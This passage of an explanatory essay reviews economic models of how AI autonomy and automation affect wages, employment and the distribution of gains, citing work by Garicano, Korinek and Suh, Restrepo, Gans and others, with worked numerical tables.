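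A novice who can't solve any problems alone would prefer AI that can only advise. Suppose the AI can solve 85% of problems, so the novice produces 0.85 with its help. If the AI is autonomous, half a day of its time costs 0.425, because it could produce that much by solving problems itself, and the novice keeps the other 0.425. If the AI can only advise, spare agents have no other use, so competition makes their advice free and the novice keeps the full 0.85.

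Total output is higher with autonomous AI. But if the AI knows only as much as a typical worker, it can hurt novices both by competing with them for routine work and by drawing the best experts away to supervise AI. People who know exactly as much as the autonomous AI always lose. Ide and Talamàs add that the same system may be basic by a rich country's standards but advanced by a poorer country's, so its effects can differ between them.

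The model could explain why AI advice helped novices in customer support while firms advertised fewer entry-level office jobs. However, nobody in the model becomes unemployed, because there are always more problems to solve.

### When does AI stop needing a person?

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, drops that assumption and asks what would be scarce:

- If there are more problems than the available computing power can handle, computing is valuable, and so are people who save it.
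- If computing is plentiful but every problem still needs a person, all the income goes to workers, and the pay gap between experts and novices shrinks.
- If computing is plentiful and AI can work alone, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs. The income goes to whoever controls the problems, such as a firm with many customers.

Firms can escape the last outcome by creating more problems for AI to work on. To do this, they turn a vague need into a clear task, supply the data and check the result. If that costs less than the AI's work is worth, firms keep doing it until computing is scarce again. Garicano concludes that wages then stay positive but may be very low. The table extends his model to a novice who needs AI's help with every problem. The AI can solve 80% of problems, and helping takes half its time.

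| Cost of creating a problem | Price of an AI agent | Novice's pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.80 or more | 0 | 0 |

So low-skilled workers become redundant only if AI can work alone, computing is plentiful, and new problems are expensive to create. Garicano calls the point at which AI can take over completely the "autonomy threshold", and argues that it is higher for messier work. Coy's *May Your Job Be Messy* summarises a July 2026 talk in which Garicano said AI was already crossing the threshold in clear, checkable tasks, such as writing a routine contract clause, but mostly not in jobs such as nursing, which combine thinking with physical and social work. Messiness alone doesn't protect a job, since a kiosk can replace a receptionist even if visitors all want different things.

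Other evidence from 2026 suggests that the need for people is falling fastest in digital work and driving. AI agents can now complete whole programming projects, and the typical Claude Code session that produces a blog post needs only one prompt. Robotaxis carry passengers without a driver.

A single prompt doesn't show how long the user spent checking the result, though. Koren, Bárány and Wohak point out in *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) that supervising AI takes time people could spend doing the work themselves. Someone who can write two pages an hour gains nothing from an AI that produces one and a half usable pages per hour of supervision. Agents that work for longer therefore save labour only if the time spent checking their work doesn't grow in proportion.

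There is much less evidence that machines are taking over care, or even the physical examination of patients. Computing also isn't free. In Garicano's model, that means it is still scarce, but sellers with market power could also keep its price above zero.

### Why wages might rise before they collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) study what happens as machines approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can. They rank tasks by the computing each requires, and in their model machines take over the least demanding tasks first. Firms in the model can't easily make up for too little of one task by doing more of another.

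The next table applies their equations to an economy with ten machines for every worker, where one machine does as much of an automated task as one person. The number of machines stays fixed. Both columns start at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 |

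At first, automation lets people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do, and their labor is scarce. Once more than 70% of tasks are automated, too many people compete for too few remaining tasks. From about 91%, some people do automated tasks alongside machines, and everyone's wage equals the rental price of a machine.

Building more machines makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, which postpones the fall in wages. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps up with automation. In Korinek and Suh's illustration, which is not a forecast, wages grow by 2% a year in the long run if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. Wage growth peaks at 18% a year when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and drops to 6% when they take over 15%. If they take over more than 18%, wages collapse.

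Wages can keep growing only if some tasks always remain for people. If machines take over every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another scenario, machines quickly take over many tasks but leave a long tail of tasks for people. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once investment has caught up.

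The outlook for wages is worse when resources in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, are scarce. If 10% of income goes to the owners of such resources, wages peak after about ten years even if automation is slow. Using AI to speed up research improves the outlook, because new technology raises the return to both labour and capital.

Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026) seem to contradict this in *Automation and Polarization*, where they find that automation is most likely to reduce wages early on. The difference comes from their assumptions that firms can buy any number of machines at the same price and that people always keep an advantage in the most complex tasks. Under these assumptions, each fall in the price of machines raises productivity by more than the last, which eventually raises all wages. This is no reason to expect wages to rise if machines can do the complex tasks too.

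They also argue that low pay has protected some workers from automation, because replacing them saves little. As machines get cheaper, automation spreads from middle-skill tasks to all low-skill ones, and the lowest-skilled workers then suffer most.

### Paid what a machine would cost

If AI could do all valuable work, people might still have jobs. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, argues that computing power would still be limited, so it would be worth paying people to do work that frees some of it for other uses. If the computing power needed to do an hour of a translator's work could earn $15 elsewhere, an employer would pay the translator up to $15 an hour.

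Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Energy production might be a bottleneck, and live entertainment might be supplementary. AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. People may still do some supplementary work, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost. As computing expands and the number of workers doesn't, the labour share approaches zero.

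That could take a long time. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second and a human brain's at 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup>. At the lower figure, the world's computers match about 100,000 people, and capacity would have to grow about 80,000-fold to match eight billion. But AI may need far less computing than a brain to do a particular job, in which case people's share of income would shrink sooner.

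Restrepo also proves that workers' total pay would be higher than before AGI. If it weren't, workers could produce more than they were paid by forming a separate economy without AI, so a competitive market would pay them at least what they could produce there. This assumes that they wouldn't have to compete with AI companies for land or other scarce resources.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, reply that the proof compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already benefit from partial automation. In the table of wages above, for example, the wage at 100% automation is no lower than at 0%, but it is nearly 80% below its peak.

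Total pay also doesn't show losses in particular occupations. If a shortage of computing power delays automation, Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually. If firms are instead waiting for better algorithms, an occupation's pay can drop suddenly when AI learns to do the last task in that occupation.

High costs could slow the transition. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that employing people to do tasks computer vision can already do would remain worthwhile for decades, even if automation costs halved every year. That estimate dates from 2024, and general-purpose AI that firms can adapt cheaply could shorten the delay.

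### Could people keep the last tasks?

In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans agrees that the remaining work can become more valuable if it limits the quality of the whole. But he warns that the effect on wages is harder to predict once firms could plausibly automate the remaining work too.

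The four-task example of a product worth up to $1,000 illustrates his warning. Three machines, costing $30 each, do three of the tasks, and one person does the last task perfectly. The most that person can earn is the firm's profit before paying their wages, minus the profit it would make with a fourth machine instead.

| Quality of each machine | Profit with the worker, before wages | Profit with four machines | Worker's highest pay |
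|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $35 | $0 (not worth producing) | $35 |
| 0.7 | $253 | $120 | $133 |
| 0.9 | $639 | $536 | $103 |
| 1.0 | $910 | $880 | $30 |

As machines improve, they first make the last human task more valuable and then become able to do it too. Once they can do it perfectly, the worker can earn no more than the price of a machine.

People could keep some tasks because customers want a person to do them. Few fans would watch robots play football just because they played better. Korinek and Suh find that enough "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, could keep wages growing even if machines were able to do everything. Restrepo is more sceptical, and asks whether people would insist on a human therapist if an AI one were always available, knew them perfectly and never got tired.

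Whether nurses keep their jobs depends on how much extra patients would pay for care from a person. If a machine provides care for 0.30, a nurse's work is worth only 0.21 an hour. If patients would pay 0.20 more for a person, it is worth 0.35, which is enough to keep nurses in the job. Insurers would also have to pay the extra, and they may not if patients recover equally well with machine care.

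New tasks are less certain to protect workers than they were in the past. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine basic mental operations that people already perform. Someone who writes prompts for AI, for example, decides what they want, describes it, reads the result and judges it. A machine that could do all of this could do the new job as soon as it appeared. New tasks therefore help workers only while people remain better or cheaper at some part of them.

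### Who would receive the gains?

AI's owners can take most of the gains without automating everything. In the diagnosis example, an AI company with no competitors can take nearly all of the nurses' gain, even though the nurses provide all the care.

Scarce computing can have a similar effect without a monopoly. Suppose another industry would pay 0.55 for the computing needed for one diagnosis. Hospitals then have to match that price, and the most a nurse can be paid falls from 0.84 to 0.63. Data centre owners gain, however many companies sell diagnostic AI. Korinek and Suh expect these high returns to disappear once there is enough computing, but say this could take a long time.

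If one company sold the machine that provides care, it could charge at most 0.43 per patient, because above that price hiring nurses at 0.3 an hour would be cheaper. If the machine cost 0.10 per patient to run, the company could keep up to 0.33. But the price limit holds only while enough people can still do the job. If nurses retired and nobody trained to replace them, the company could charge more than 0.43.

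If AI became plentiful and many companies sold it, the gains could go to businesses that control access to customers, such as hospital chains or insurers. The gains would go to patients only if those businesses also had to compete.

In Restrepo's model, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing in the long run. He suggests sharing it through a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource, like land. Thompson and colleagues warn that such wealth could give AI companies' shareholders so much political power that workers might end up being paid less than the value of what they produce.
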